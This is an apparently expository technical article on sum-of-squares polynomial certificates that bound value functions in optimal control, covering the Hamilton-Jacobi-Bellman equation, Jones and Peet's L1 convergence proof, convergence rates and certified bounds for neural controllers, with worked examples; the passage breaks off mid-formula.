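# Sum-of-squares value-function certificates and the verification of learned controllers

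## Value functions, polynomial inequalities and sums of squares

Optimal control is the mathematical study of how to steer a system, such as an aircraft, a chemical reactor or a power grid, over time at the lowest total cost. A controller reads the system's state and chooses an input, and the designer decides what counts as cost, for example fuel burnt or distance from a target. The central object is the value function, which gives the lowest total cost that any admissible controller can achieve from each state and time. An engineer who had the value function could derive the best controller from it and measure how far any other controller falls short, but for most nonlinear systems nobody can write the function down.

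A certificate is a function that satisfies inequalities a computer can check, and these inequalities prove a bound on how the system behaves. Sum-of-squares optimisation is a method for finding polynomial certificates. It computes polynomials that provably lie below the value function, and under suitable assumptions their average error shrinks to zero as their degree grows. Engineers increasingly obtain controllers by training a neural network on a numerical reward, but such controllers come with no proof about their cost or safety. Attempts to prove these properties with polynomials all start from the same few definitions and one short identity.

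### The control problem and its value function

The state x is a list of n real numbers, such as positions and velocities. At each moment the controller picks an input u from an allowed set U, and the state moves according to dx/dt = f(x,u). Up to a fixed final time T the system accumulates a running cost c(x,u,t), and at the end it incurs a terminal cost g(x(T)). The value function is

V*(x,t) = inf over admissible inputs of [ ∫ₜᵀ c(x(s),u(s),s) ds + g(x(T)) ],

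where "inf" means the greatest lower bound. One particular controller π, which sets u = π(x), has a policy value V^π(x,t): the same expression, evaluated on the inputs that π actually produces. No controller beats the optimum, so V* ≤ V^π everywhere. Work on learning usually speaks of a reward to maximise, which is cost with the sign changed.

A small example has a value function simple enough to write out. Jones and Peet (2020), in *Polynomial Approximation of Value Functions and Nonlinear Controller Design with Performance Bounds*, take a single state with dx/dt = xu, inputs |u| ≤ 1, final time T = 1, no running cost and terminal cost g(x) = x. The controller therefore wants x to be as low as possible at time 1. If x starts positive, the best input is u = −1, which shrinks x towards zero without ever crossing it. If x starts negative, the best input is u = +1, which drives x further from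 zero. A state that starts at zero stays there whatever the controller does. Hence

V*(x,t) = e^(t−1)x for x > 0, e^(1−t)x for x < 0, and 0 at x = 0.

At time 0, V* has slope 2.72 to the left of zero and 0.37 to the right, so the value function has a kink there even though f, c and g are simple polynomials.

In general V* satisfies a partial differential equation, which follows from looking at a very short stretch of time. Over that stretch the best controller pays a little running cost and arrives at a new state, and the payment plus the value at the new state must equal the value at the old one. Letting the stretch shrink to zero gives the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation,

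∂V/∂t + min over u in U of [ c(x,u,t) + ∇V·f(x,u) ] = 0, with V(x,T) = g(x),

where ∇V is the vector of derivatives of V with respect to the state. The input that attains the minimum is the optimal one. So whoever has V* also has the optimal controller, at the price of one small minimisation at each state. In the example the minimum is −|x ∂V/∂x|, and both formulas for V* satisfy the equation away from zero. At zero the derivative does not exist. Mathematicians handle such points with viscosity solutions, a generalised notion of solution that tests a kinked function by touching it with smooth functions from above and below. When U is closed and bounded, the functions f, c and g vary at a bounded rate on bounded regions, and nothing restricts the state, V* is the only viscosity solution.

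Solving the equation is the hard part. The number of points in a grid over the state space grows exponentially with dimension, and 100 points in each of six dimensions make a trillion. *Residual-Driven Basis and Data Selection for Polynomial Approximation of High-Dimensional Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations* (2026) gives this growth as the reason to look beyond grids. It also describes an older alternative, Pontryagin's maximum principle, which replaces the equation with a boundary-value problem along a single trajectory. Solving that problem gives the value and its gradient at one starting point. However, the principle gives only necessary conditions for optimality, and each new starting point needs a new solution.

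### Controllers trained on a reward

Reinforcement learning avoids solving the HJB equation. A neural policy is a controller that uses a neural network to map the measured state to the input u. Each layer of the network multiplies its incoming numbers by a matrix of adjustable weights, adds a constant to each result, and applies a fixed nonlinear function, commonly the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0,z), or tanh(z). Training starts with arbitrary weights. The algorithm runs the controller from many sampled starting states, usually in simulation, adds up the reward along each run, and shifts the weights in a direction that should raise the average total. It repeats this a very large number of times. Many algorithms also train a second network to estimate the policy value, because a good estimate makes the weight changes less noisy.

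The loop doesn't need a formula for f, only a system or simulator it can run. But it proves nothing, because a controller with a high average reward over the sampled runs can still perform disastrously from a state that no run visited.

A neural controller built from ReLU or tanh units is not a polynomial of any degree. The ReLU function max(0,z) is zero on a half-line, while a polynomial that vanishes on an interval vanishes everywhere. The function tanh(z) stays between −1 and 1, which no nonconstant polynomial does. This is a problem for sum-of-squares methods, which need polynomial data, because the closed loop f(x,π(x)), the system combined with its neural controller, is not polynomial even when f is. A polynomial can approximate the network on a bounded region, but sharp bends require a high degree, and some error always remains that any proof must account for. Researchers have several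 ways around this problem, including describing each ReLU exactly with polynomial constraints.

### An identity that holds for every controller

Let P(x,t) be any smooth function at all. Its Bellman residual is

H_P(x,u,t) = ∂P/∂t + c(x,u,t) + ∇P·f(x,u).

Now follow any trajectory of the system. By the chain rule, P changes along it at the rate ∂P/∂t + ∇P·f, which equals H_P − c. Integrating from 0 to T gives P(x(T),T) − P(x₀,0) = ∫H_P dt − ∫c dt. Moving the running cost to one side and adding the terminal cost to both yields

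total cost = P(x₀,0) + ∫₀ᵀ H_P dt + g(x(T)) − P(x(T),T).

The identity is exact. P(x₀,0) estimates the total cost, the integral corrects this estimate for running cost that P does not account for, and the last two terms correct it for P's error at the end of the trajectory. The identity holds whether the inputs come from a formula, a neural network or a human pilot. *Nonlinear optimal control synthesis via occupation measures* (Henrion, Lasserre and Savorgnan, 2008) applies it to the optimal trajectory to find where a polynomial bound loses accuracy. *Symmetry reduction and recovery of trajectories of optimal control problems via measure relaxations* (Augier, Henrion and colleagues, 2023) bases its whole method on the chain-rule step.

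The corrections give bounds on the total cost when their signs are known. A function P is a subsolution if H_P ≥ 0 for every state in a region Ω, every input in U and every time, and P(x,T) ≤ g(x) on Ω. Both corrections are then at least zero, so the total cost is at least P(x₀,0) under any controller. Taking the best controller gives P ≤ V*, and therefore P ≤ V^π for every π. The bound thus applies to a neural policy without any analysis of the network.

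A lower bound on cost, however, shows only how well a controller could possibly do. Showing that a given controller π does reasonably well takes an upper bound, which requires reversing the inequalities so that H_P(x,π(x),t) ≤ 0 along the closed loop and P(x,T) ≥ g(x). A function P with these properties is called a supersolution for π, and it satisfies V^π ≤ P. Because π appears inside the first inequality, checking it means dealing with the full complexity of the network. The only way to avoid this is to require H_P ≤ 0 for all inputs in U. But P is then an upper bound on the cost of every controller, including the worst, so it is usually too pessimistic to be useful.

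The example can be worked by hand. The polynomial P(x,t) = x − 1.5(1 − t) has residual 1.5 + xu, which is nonnegative whenever |x| ≤ 1.5 and |u| ≤ 1, and at the final time P equals g. So P is a subsolution on that region, and no controller that starts at x₀ = 0.5 can finish below −1. The controller that always sets u = 0 gives an upper bound. Under it, the function P(x,t) = x has residual xu = 0, so its cost from 0.5 is exactly 0.5. The optimal cost from 0.5 therefore lies between −1 and 0.5, and the formula for V* gives about 0.18. The gap between the bounds is wide because the polynomials have degree one.

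The argument requires the trajectory to stay in the region where the inequalities hold, which here is |x| ≤ 1.5. In one unit of time, no input can multiply |x| by more than e, so a state that starts with |x₀| ≤ 0.5 stays within |x| ≤ 1.36 and the argument is sound. From x₀ = −1, the same P gives a lower bound of −2.5, but the input u = 1 takes the state to −2.72. The bound is false because the trajectory leaves the region. In general, Jones and Peet require Ω to contain every state that the system can reach from the starting set Λ, under any input and within the horizon.

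One can also impose the region Ω as a constraint, so that only controllers that keep the state in Ω are admissible. The lower bound then holds automatically for these controllers, but one must also prove that a learned controller stays in Ω. Such constraints can even make the value function discontinuous.

### From inequalities to sums of squares

When f, c, g and P are all polynomials, so is the residual, and finding a subsolution means finding a P whose residual is nonnegative throughout a region. Parrilo (2000), in *Structured Semidefinite Programs and Semialgebraic Geometry Methods in Robustness and Optimization*, notes that even deciding whether a given polynomial is nonnegative is NP-hard from degree four upwards. A method that is always correct is therefore unlikely to be fast on every large instance, so he replaced nonnegativity with a stronger condition that a computer can test efficiently.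 A polynomial is a sum of squares (SOS) if it equals q₁² + … + qₖ² for some polynomials q₁, …, qₖ. Writing a polynomial this way proves that it is never negative.

One of Parrilo's examples is

F = 2x₁⁴ + 2x₁³x₂ − x₁²x₂² + 5x₂⁴.

Collect the monomials of half the degree into a vector z = (x₁², x₂², x₁x₂) and look for a symmetric matrix Q with F = zᵀQz. There are many, because the entries of z are related: x₁² times x₂² is the same as x₁x₂ squared. All the candidates have the form

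| | x₁² | x₂² | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁² | 2 | −λ | 1 |
| x₂² | −λ | 5 | 0 |
| x₁x₂ | 1 | 0 | 2λ − 1 |

with λ free. At λ = 0 the last diagonal entry is −1, so the matrix has a negative eigenvalue and proves nothing. At λ = 3 no eigenvalue is negative, and factoring the matrix gives

F = ½(2x₁² − 3x₂² + x₁x₂)² + ½(x₂² + 3x₁x₂)².

The same method works for any polynomial. F is a sum of squares exactly when some matrix Q without negative eigenvalues satisfies F = zᵀQz, and matching coefficients turns that equation into linear conditions on the entries of Q. Optimising a linear objective over such matrices is a semidefinite programme (SDP), a convex problem that general-purpose solvers can handle efficiently. Because the coefficients of P enter the residual linearly, a solver can search for P and for the proof that P is a subsolution at the same time.

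So far the proof covers all real values of the variables, which is far too much to ask. The residual 1.5 + xu from the example is negative at x = 10, u = −1, and only has to be nonnegative for |x| ≤ 1.5 and |u| ≤ 1. Multipliers confine the claim to a region. If the region consists of the points where polynomials g₁, …, g_m are all nonnegative (a semialgebraic set), it suffices to write

p = s₀ + s₁g₁ + … + s_m g_m, with every sᵢ a sum of squares.

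Inside the region every term on the right is nonnegative, and outside it the formula makes no claim. For the example the multipliers can be plain positive constants:

1.5 + xu = ⅓(x + 1.5u)² + ⅓(2.25 − x²) + ¾(1 − u²).

Multiplying out confirms the equality. This equality and the fact that P equals g at the final time form a complete certificate for the lower bound of −1 found above.

A 1993 theorem by Mihai Putinar guarantees that such a formula exists if p is strictly positive on the region and the description of the region makes its boundedness evident. For the second condition, Jones and Peet require one of the inequalities gᵢ ≥ 0 to describe a bounded set by itself. In a control problem none does, since one inequality limits the state, another the input and a third the time. Augier and colleagues require only that some combination of the gᵢ with SOS multipliers describe a bounded set.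 Adding up a ball constraint on the state, a ball constraint on the input and t(T − t) achieves that. The theorem is limited in practice because it sets no cap on the degree of the multipliers and does not apply to a polynomial that equals zero somewhere in the region.

Without multipliers the gap between "nonnegative" and "sum of squares" is real. David Hilbert showed in the nineteenth century that the two notions coincide only for polynomials in one variable, for quadratic polynomials, and for polynomials of degree four in two variables. The standard counterexample is due to Theodore Motzkin:

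M = x⁴y² + x²y⁴ + 1 − 3x²y².

The average of the first three terms of M is at least their geometric mean, x²y², so M is never negative. But M is not a sum of squares, and Parrilo reports that adding a constant to it, however large, does not make it one. Fixing a different variable in Motzkin's three-variable form gives a related polynomial whose minimum is 0, and the best lower bound that sums of squares can prove for it is about −0.178. Multiplying the three-variable form by x² + y² + z² gives a sum of squares, which proves that the form is never negative. On a bounded region, Putinar's theorem guarantees that M plus any positive constant has a certificate of some degree.

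If the solver finds a sum-of-squares certificate, it proves the inequality, up to numerical error in the solver. When the search fails, the inequality may be false, or it may be true but have no proof at the degree the solver tried.

These ideas came together around 2000. In his thesis, Parrilo acknowledges earlier work on the algebra, including Naum Shor's bound for the minimum of a polynomial. His contribution was to combine that algebra with semidefinite programming and theorems of real algebraic geometry, and to apply the result to control. Lasserre (2024) dates his moment-SOS hierarchy, a sequence of ever larger semidefinite programmes that give ever better bounds, to 2000 as well. He first designed it for global polynomial optimisation, and he and others later applied it to optimal control. In 2004 Prajna and Jadbabaie applied the same tools to safety in *Safety Verification of Hybrid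 Systems Using Barrier Certificates*. Their barrier certificate is a function B of the state that is at most zero on all starting states, positive on all unsafe states, and never increasing along the motion at points where B = 0. These conditions ensure that no trajectory goes from a starting state to an unsafe one, and they can be checked without computing the reachable set. *A Framework for Worst-Case and Stochastic Safety Verification Using Barrier Certificates* extends the idea to random disturbances, where the certificate bounds the probability of reaching an unsafe state. *How suboptimal is my stochastic network controller allowed to be?* (2026) describes parallel work on costs, in which Horowitz and Burdick used sums of squares to find polynomials that bound the value function of certain random systems above and below.

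### Three ways to measure the error

How close a subsolution P is to V* depends on how the distance between them is measured. Suppose that, on an interval of length 1, P equals V* except for a triangular dip below it, 0.01 wide and 1 deep. The maximum gap between the two functions is then 1, but the average gap is only 0.005.

The L1 error is the area between cloth and ceiling, here 0.005 square metres. The uniform error, written L∞, is the largest vertical gap, here one metre. The Sobolev error, written W^{1,∞}, is the largest gap plus the largest difference in slope. The sides of the fold drop one metre in half a centimetre, a slope of 200, so the Sobolev error is 201. Halving the width of the fold halves the L1 error, leaves the uniform error unchanged and roughly doubles the Sobolev error. On a bounded region, a small Sobolev error implies a small uniform error, which in turn implies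 a small L1 error.

The optimal input depends on ∇V, not on V itself, so the slopes matter for control. They are also difficult to approximate with polynomials. In the running example, the slope of V* jumps at zero, where a polynomial can have only one slope. In a minimum-time problem, Henrion and colleagues also found that their polynomials fitted the value function poorly at points where it was not differentiable.

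The L1 error is nevertheless the natural one to minimise, because a semidefinite programme can do so through a linear objective. A subsolution P never exceeds V*, so the absolute error |V* − P| is V* − P, and its integral is the integral of V* minus the integral of P. The integral of V* is unknown but fixed, so minimising the L1 error is equivalent to maximising the integral of P, which is linear in P's coefficients.

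## How the polynomial programme works and what its L1 theorem proves

Maximising the integral of P makes sense only if P stays below V*, so the subsolution inequalities have to enter the same optimisation problem. Jones and Peet combine them as follows. Let h_Ω be a polynomial that is nonnegative exactly on the state region Ω, and h_U one that is nonnegative exactly on the input set U. Let Λ be the set of starting states for which the bound should be accurate, and w(x,t) a positive weight. For a chosen degree d, the solver has to

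maximise ∫₀ᵀ ∫_Λ w(x,t) P(x,t) dx dt

subject to

g(x) − P(x,T) = k₀ + s₀h_Ω,

∂P/∂t + c + ∇P·f = k₁ + s₁h_Ω + s₂h_U + s₃t(T − t).

Here P is a polynomial in x and t, k₀ and s₀ are sums of squares of polynomials in x, and k₁, s₁, s₂ and s₃ are sums of squares of polynomials in x, u and t. All of them have degree at most d.

For states in Ω, inputs in U and times between 0 and T, both right-hand sides are nonnegative, so P satisfies the two subsolution inequalities. The constraints are linear in the unknown coefficients, and so is the objective, because the integral of each monomial over Λ and [0,T] is a constant computable in advance. The problem is therefore a semidefinite programme.

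### The choice of objective

Without an objective, the programme could return a P far below V*. For example, if the running cost is never negative and the terminal cost lies between 0 and some M, every negative constant is a subsolution. Maximising the weighted integral of P raises P towards V* and so minimises the weighted L1 error.

The weight determines where P should be accurate. A constant weight counts errors equally over Λ and the time interval, while a weight concentrated at t = 0 ignores errors at later times. Henrion and colleagues began in 2008 by concentrating the weight on a single starting state. They used occupation measures, which record how much time a trajectory spends in each part of the state and input space. The dynamics impose linear equations on these measures, and the dual of the resulting optimisation problem is to find a polynomial subsolution with the largest possible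 value at the starting state.

Henrion and colleagues tested the method on a point mass that has to reach the origin at rest in minimum time, with limits on its thrust and on its velocity in one direction. From position −0.5 and velocity −0.8, the true minimum is 2.6111. The lower bound was 1.3882 at degree 6, 2.1533 at degree 10, 2.5335 at degree 14 and 2.6061 at degree 18, the last within 0.2 per cent of the true minimum. But the degree-18 polynomial was a loose bound at most other starting states, because the objective did not take accuracy there into account. They then replaced the single state with a uniform distribution over a set, and noted that this minimises the L1 error on the set. At any given degree, the polynomial was less accurate when the set was wider.

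In discrete time, where an input u takes the state x to F(x,u) in one step, the corresponding inequality is P(x) ≤ c(x,u) + rP(F(x,u)), with a discount factor r below 1. Applying it at each step along a trajectory shows that P(x) is at most the total discounted cost. Work on sum-of-squares dynamic programming in 2012 used this inequality for systems with random disturbances, averaging P over the possible next states, and also obtained a lower bound on the optimal cost.

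### Why the L1 error tends to zero

Others proved L1 convergence before Jones and Peet. Korda, Henrion and Jones (2018), in *Convergence rates of moment-sum-of-squares hierarchies for optimal control problems*, trace convergence at single points to a 2008 paper by Lasserre, Henrion, Prieur and Trélat, and L1 convergence to a 2014 paper by Henrion and Pauwels. They state the L1 result assuming that the velocities f(x,u) available at each state form a convex set. Jones and Peet replace this assumption with the requirement that no trajectory from Λ can leave Ω. Their proof has five steps.

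The proof starts from the fact that, when the state is unconstrained, V* is Lipschitz on bounded regions, meaning its value changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. Such a function can have kinks but no jumps, and by Rademacher's theorem it is differentiable everywhere except on a set of zero volume. Wherever the derivative exists, V* satisfies the HJB equation, so the smallest residual over all inputs is zero and the residual for any input is at least zero. V* is therefore a subsolution wherever it is differentiable.

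The second step removes the kinks by replacing V* at each point with a weighted average of its values within a small radius σ. For a fixed input the residual is linear in V, so averaging V* also averages its residuals, which are nonnegative. But those residuals use f and c at neighbouring points, while the residual of the new function uses f and c at the centre. This difference can make the new residual negative, by at most (L_V L_f + 2L_c)σ, where L_V, L_f and L_c are the Lipschitz constants of V*, f and c. A small enough σ therefore gives a smooth function J that is within δ of V* and whose residual is at least −δ.

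The third step replaces J with a polynomial. On a bounded region, some polynomial matches J, its time derivative and its gradient, each to within δ. If M is the maximum speed |f| on the region, replacing J with this polynomial lowers the residual by at most (1 + M)δ, so the residual remains at least −(2 + M)δ. At the final time, the polynomial exceeds g by at most 2δ.

Both violations disappear in the fourth step, which subtracts

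ρ(t) = (2 + M)δ(T − t) + 2δ.

Because ρ falls at the rate (2 + M)δ, subtracting it from the polynomial raises the residual by (2 + M)δ. At time T, it also lowers the polynomial by the required 2δ. The result, R, satisfies both inequalities strictly. In the running example with |x| ≤ 2.4, M is 2.4 and T is 1. With δ = 0.01, ρ is 0.064 at time 0 and 0.02 at time 1, so R stays within 0.084 of V* everywhere. Choosing a small enough δ brings R as close to V* as desired.

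Because the inequalities for R are strict, Putinar's theorem guarantees that they have sum-of-squares certificates of some finite degree. Once d is large enough to admit R and its certificates, R is a candidate in the programme. The optimal polynomial P_d therefore has an integral at least as large as R's, so its L1 error is no larger than R's.

R, the polynomial constructed in the proof, is close to V* at every point, but P_d need not be. The programme ranks candidates only by their integrals, so a polynomial with a narrow, deep dip ranks above R if the dip removes less area than R's small error does across the whole domain. The theorem therefore guarantees only that the average error vanishes.

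### What the theorem assumes

The functions f, c and g must be polynomials, the horizon must be finite, and Ω and U must be bounded sets defined by polynomial inequalities. The most demanding condition, which the lower bound also requires, is that Ω contain every state reachable from Λ. Here it also guarantees that restricting the problem to Ω does not change its value on Λ, so V* is Lipschitz there.

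This condition is easy to miss. One of Jones and Peet's examples is a point mass with acceleration u between −1 and 1 over five units of time. They intend Ω to be large enough and choose a disc of radius 10 in the position-velocity plane. But from position 0 and velocity 1, which belongs to Λ, constant acceleration u = 1 takes the mass to position 5 + 12.5 = 17.5, outside the disc, so the convergence theorem does not apply. The polynomial is still a valid lower bound for controllers that keep the state inside the disc, and it lies below V* at any starting state whose optimal trajectory stays inside.

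### Sublevel sets

Many safety questions concern sets of states, such as those from which a system can be steered into a target region. Suppose the running cost is zero and the terminal cost g is negative exactly on the target. A state can then reach the target at time T exactly when V*(x,0) < 0. Since P ≤ V*, the set where P(x,0) < 0 contains all these states and possibly others. If the target is dangerous, every state outside that set is provably safe.

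Jones and Peet show that the excess shrinks when all the weight is on one time s. For any fixed threshold a, the volume of the states in Λ where P_d(x,s) ≤ a but V*(x,s) > a tends to zero as d grows. The proof splits these states into two groups. Those where V* exceeds a by less than η form a layer whose volume tends to zero with η. At the others, P_d is below V* by at least η, so their volume is at most the L1 error divided by η. With an L1 error of 0.01 and η = 0.1, that volume is at most 0.1.

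The result holds for sets where the function is at most a, but can fail for sets where it is less than a. In Jones and Peet's counterexample, V is 0 up to x = 0.25, rises linearly to 1 at x = 0.75, and stays at 1 until x = 1. The approximation J_d equals V up to 0.75 and 1 − 1/d beyond. Its error is at most 1/d, but the set where J_d < 1 is the whole interval, while the set where V < 1 ends at 0.75, so their lengths differ by 0.25 for every d. Reachable sets are defined with the strict inequality, so the outer bound on a reachable set is always valid but may not become tight. Jones and Peet expect the two kinds of set to differ little in practice. They computed an outer bound of this type at degree 10 for the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three states, and it followed the simulated trajectories closely.

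### A certified bound with an unknown error

At every degree d for which the solver finds a solution, P_d lies below V* at every point of Λ and at every time. This holds for a rough polynomial of degree 4 as fully as for an accurate one of degree 24. The guarantee on the L1 error is weaker, since the error is guaranteed to be small only in the limit as d grows. The proof doesn't give a degree at which the error falls below, say, 0.01, because that degree depends on how well polynomials approximate the unknown V* and on how large Putinar's certificates are.

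An engineer who has solved the programme at degree 8 thus has a correct lower bound on V* but does not know how far below V* it lies. Solving again at a higher degree helps only a little. As d increases, the optimal integral can rise but cannot fall, because every earlier candidate remains available. If it stops rising, P_d may be close to V*, or it may improve only at a much higher degree.

An upper bound settles the matter. If W is a supersolution for some controller π, then P ≤ V* ≤ V^π ≤ W on Λ, and so

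∫(V* − P) ≤ ∫(W − P).

The right-hand side contains only known polynomials, so it gives a certified bound on the L1 error at the given degree without requiring V*. The bound can be pessimistic because W − P is the sum of three gaps: W's distance above the cost of π, the excess of that cost over the optimum, and the error of P. One cannot tell from a large value alone which gap is responsible.

Finding W is harder than finding P. For a fixed polynomial controller π, the condition H_W(x,π(x),t) ≤ 0 is linear in W, and the search is again a semidefinite programme. If π is also unknown, the term ∇W·f(x,π(x)) multiplies the unknown coefficients of W by those of π, and the problem is no longer convex. The running example shows this on 1 ≤ x ≤ 2. The function 3 + t + x has residual 1 + xu, which is at most zero under u = −1, and the function 3 + t − x has residual 1 − xu, which is at most zero under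 u = 1. Both are therefore valid upper certificates. Their average, 3 + t, is not, because its residual is 1 under every input, so the set of upper certificates is not convex. Subsolutions avoid this problem because their inequality must hold for all inputs, so no controller has to be chosen.

Jones and Peet cite a 2011 method by Jennawasin, Kawanishi and Narikiyo that computes polynomial upper and lower bounds on the value function, but has no theorem on how close they come to it. In 2014 Leong, Horowitz and Burdick considered only linearly solvable problems, a class of problems with random disturbances in which a logarithmic change of variable makes the HJB equation linear. Their approximate value function was an upper bound on the cost of the resulting controller. Jones and Peet describe this bound as conservative and say the method offered no way to refine it.

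Simulating any admissible controller from a starting state x₀ gives a cost that is an upper bound on V*(x₀), up to simulation error. This takes less computation than finding W, but it bounds V* at only one starting state at a time. Henrion and colleagues used this method on a nonlinear system with two state variables, for several starting states on the edge of a square. They divided the difference between the simulated cost and the polynomial lower bound by the average of the two. The largest ratio was 0.2275 at degree 6, 0.0629 at degree 8 and 0.0567 at degree 12. They suspected that the ratio barely improved after degree 8 because of numerical difficulties in the solver. These figures cover only the starting states they tried, whereas ∫(W − P) covers all of Λ.

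### The running example by hand

The running example's value function has no kink inside the region 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, and everything can be computed exactly there. With s = 1 − t as the time remaining, the value function is V* = xe^(−s), and the best input is always u = −1. A state that starts in the region stays between 0 and e under any input.

Take P = tx. At the final time it equals x, as it should. Its residual is x + txu = x(1 + tu), and both factors are nonnegative, so P is a subsolution. Because ∫x dx from 0 to 1 is ½, the L1 error is half the area between e^(−s) and t = 1 − s:

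½(0.6321 − 0.5) = 0.066.

The factor 1 − s consists of the first two terms of the power series for e^(−s). Two more terms give

P = x(1 − s + s²/2 − s³/6).

The factor in brackets is positive for s between 0 and 1, so the residual is smallest at u = −1, where it equals xs³/6. This is nonnegative, so P is again a subsolution. Its L1 error is ½(0.6321 − 0.6250) = 0.0036, about a nineteenth of the earlier value.

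Stopping the series after a positive term gives upper bounds instead. For W = x(1 − s + s²/2), the residual under the controller u = −1 is −xs²/2, so W is a supersolution for that controller. Adding the terms −s³/6 and s⁴/24 inside the brackets gives a tighter upper bound.

| Lower bound P | Upper bound W | True L1 error of P | Certified gap ∫(W − P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x(1 − s) | x(1 − s + s²/2) | 0.066 | 0.083 |
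| x(1 − s + s²/2 − s³/6) | x(1 − s + s²/2) | 0.0036 | 0.021 |
| x(1 − s + s²/2 − s³/6) | x(1 − s + s²/2 − s³/6 + s⁴/24) | 0.0036 | 0.0042 |

Only the third column requires knowing V*. In the second row, the gap is almost six times the true error because W is much less accurate than P.

The example also shows why the proof needs its downward shift. Let Ω be the interval from 0 to 3, with h_Ω = x(3 − x). Although P = tx is a subsolution, it has no certificate of the programme's form at any degree. Its residual x(1 + tu) vanishes at x = 0, so k₁, s₂ and s₃ must vanish there too. They are sums of squares, so they must also be divisible by x². Comparing the terms proportional to x then gives 1 + tu = 3s₁(0,u,t). This is impossible because the left side is −1 at t = 2 and u = −1, and a sum of squares is never negative. Subtracting 0.002(1 − t) from P raises the residual by 0.002 everywhere. The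 residual is then strictly positive, so Putinar's theorem guarantees a certificate, and the shift adds only 0.001 to the L1 error.

### Numerical results across the kink

Jones and Peet ran their programme on the same system with Λ = [−0.5, 0.5], which contains the kink at zero. They used the state region |x| ≤ 2.4, a constant weight, and degrees from 4 to 24. At degree 16 the difference V* − P was positive everywhere on Λ and below 0.1125. The smallest L1 error, 0.0203, occurred at degree 24. They report that convergence slowed after degree 5.

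Since Λ has length 1 and the horizon is 1, the L1 error of 0.0203 is also the mean error. This is about 7 per cent of the mean of |V*| over the same region, which is 0.294. The hand-made polynomial of degree 4 had an error of 0.0036 over a region of the same area, less than a fifth of the solver's error at degree 24. The two cases have the same system, cost and horizon, and the obvious difference between them is the kink.

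Jones and Peet could measure these errors only because this V* has a formula. The small pointwise error is encouraging, but it was observed in one system with a single state, and the theorem does not guarantee it.

### How fast the error shrinks

Korda and colleagues derived what they believed to be the first convergence rate for this kind of programme. They study a problem with an infinite horizon, in which a cost incurred at time t counts with weight e^(−βt) for a discount rate β > 0. Their bound on the L1 error is

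O(1/log log d),

where d is the degree of the polynomial P. The notation means that for large d the error is at most a constant times 1/log log d, and the constant depends on the problem. A finite horizon gives the same rate, with a downward shift like the one in Jones and Peet's proof.

The two logarithms have separate causes. To approximate V* and its gradient to within ε, a polynomial needs a degree D of order 1/ε. The solver then needs a certificate for a residual of about that degree. Korda and colleagues bound the certificate's degree using a 2007 result by Nie and Schweighofer. This bound is exponential in a quantity that itself grows exponentially with D, so it is doubly exponential in 1/ε.

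If the error at degree d were exactly C/ln ln d for some constant C, halving it would require doubling ln ln d, which means squaring ln d. Starting from degree 20, where ln d is 2.996, the degree would have to rise to e^(8.97), or about 7,900, and no solver could handle a programme of that degree.

A better bound on certificates improves the rate. Baldi and Mourrain (2023), in *On the Effective Putinar's Positivstellensatz and Moment Approximation*, proved that a strictly positive polynomial p of degree D has a certificate at every level

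ℓ ≥ K D^(3.5NL) (‖p‖/p_min)^(2.5NL).

The level ℓ caps the degree of the certificate. N is the number of variables, p_min is the smallest value of p on the region, ‖p‖ is its largest absolute value on the surrounding cube [−1,1]^N, and K is a constant that depends on N and on the polynomials describing the region. L is the Łojasiewicz exponent, which relates a point's distance from the region to the amount by which it violates the inequalities. L equals 1 if, at every point of the region, the gradients of the inequalities that hold with equality there are linearly independent. The ratio ‖p‖/p_min appears because a polynomial that comes close to zero on the region needs a higher-degree certificate.

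In *Convergence rates for the moment-SoS hierarchy*, Schlosser, Tacchi and Lazarev (2024) applied this bound to the discounted problem, where N now counts both states and inputs. Under the assumptions of Korda and colleagues, the L1 error is O(1/log ℓ) for certificates of degree at most 2ℓ. Halving a bound of the form C/ln ℓ requires squaring ℓ, for example going from level 20 to level 400.

If the boundary of the state region is also smooth enough, the error bound becomes O(ℓ^(−1/(6NL))). The exponent comes from Baldi and Mourrain's formula. An approximation of degree D has an error of order 1/D, and a shift of the same order keeps p_min at about β/D while ‖p‖ stays bounded. The required level therefore grows like D^(3.5NL) times D^(2.5NL), which is D^(6NL). For one state and one input, with L = 1, halving the error multiplies the level by 2¹², or 4,096. Level 20 becomes level 81,920, a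 much larger increase than under the logarithmic rate. The power law eventually gives the better bound, but only at levels far beyond practical use.

These rates are all worst-case upper bounds, and actual errors can fall much faster. The hand-made polynomials cut the error by a factor of nineteen between degrees 2 and 4. Korda and colleagues identify the 2007 certificate bound as the main weakness of their estimate. The rates therefore don't show what degree a particular problem needs, and a computed gap ∫(W − P) is far more informative.

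The convergence rates also exclude many control problems. Korda and colleagues assume that the gradient of V* is Lipschitz, and Schlosser and colleagues weaken this only to a gradient that varies continuously in a controlled way. Both conditions rule out kinks, including the one in the running example. In discrete time, where the inequality contains no derivatives, Korda and colleagues need only V* itself to be Lipschitz. For a continuous-time problem with a kink, Jones and Peet's theorem still guarantees that the L1 error tends to zero, but neither set of rates applies.

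## What a small L1 error says about a controller

An engineer can use a polynomial P below V* to judge an existing controller or to build a new one. A small L1 error is much more useful for judging a controller than for building one.

For any controller π, the mean of V^π − P at time 0 over the starting states in Λ equals the mean excess cost of π, which is the mean of V^π − V*, plus the mean of V* − P. If the mean of V* − P is 0.01, comparing π with P overstates its mean excess cost by exactly 0.01, whether π is a formula or a neural network. This holds only for the average over Λ. At a single starting state, P may lie far below V*, and the comparison then makes a good controller look poor.

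### Controllers that follow the gradient

At each state, a controller built from an approximate value function J chooses the input that minimises c + ∇J·f. It therefore depends on the gradient of J, which can be inaccurate even when the L1 or uniform error in J is small.

In the running example with x > 0, this rule gives u = −1 where J slopes upwards and u = +1 where it slopes downwards. The state therefore moves downhill on J and stops at the first local minimum. Jones and Peet (2025), in *Bounding the Error of Value Functions in Sobolev Norm*, used this to construct a counterexample. They took

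J(x,t) = V*(x,t) + √ε·sin(x/ε),

whose uniform error √ε tends to zero with ε, while its gradient error grows like 1/√ε. At ε = 0.0001 the ripple is 0.01 high and its slope reaches 100, whereas the slope of V* is at most 1 for positive x. J then has a local minimum about every 0.0006. A state that starts at 1 gets stuck almost at once and finishes near 1, although the optimal controller would bring it to 0.37. The excess cost stays near 0.63 however small ε becomes. Jones and Peet simulated the system for ε down to 1/20,000, and the cost did not approach the optimum.

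One might hope that subsolutions avoid such traps, since their inequalities restrict the slopes of P. They do not. For a small positive κ, let

P(x,t) = V*(x,t) − κ(1 − t) − e^(t−1)D(x),

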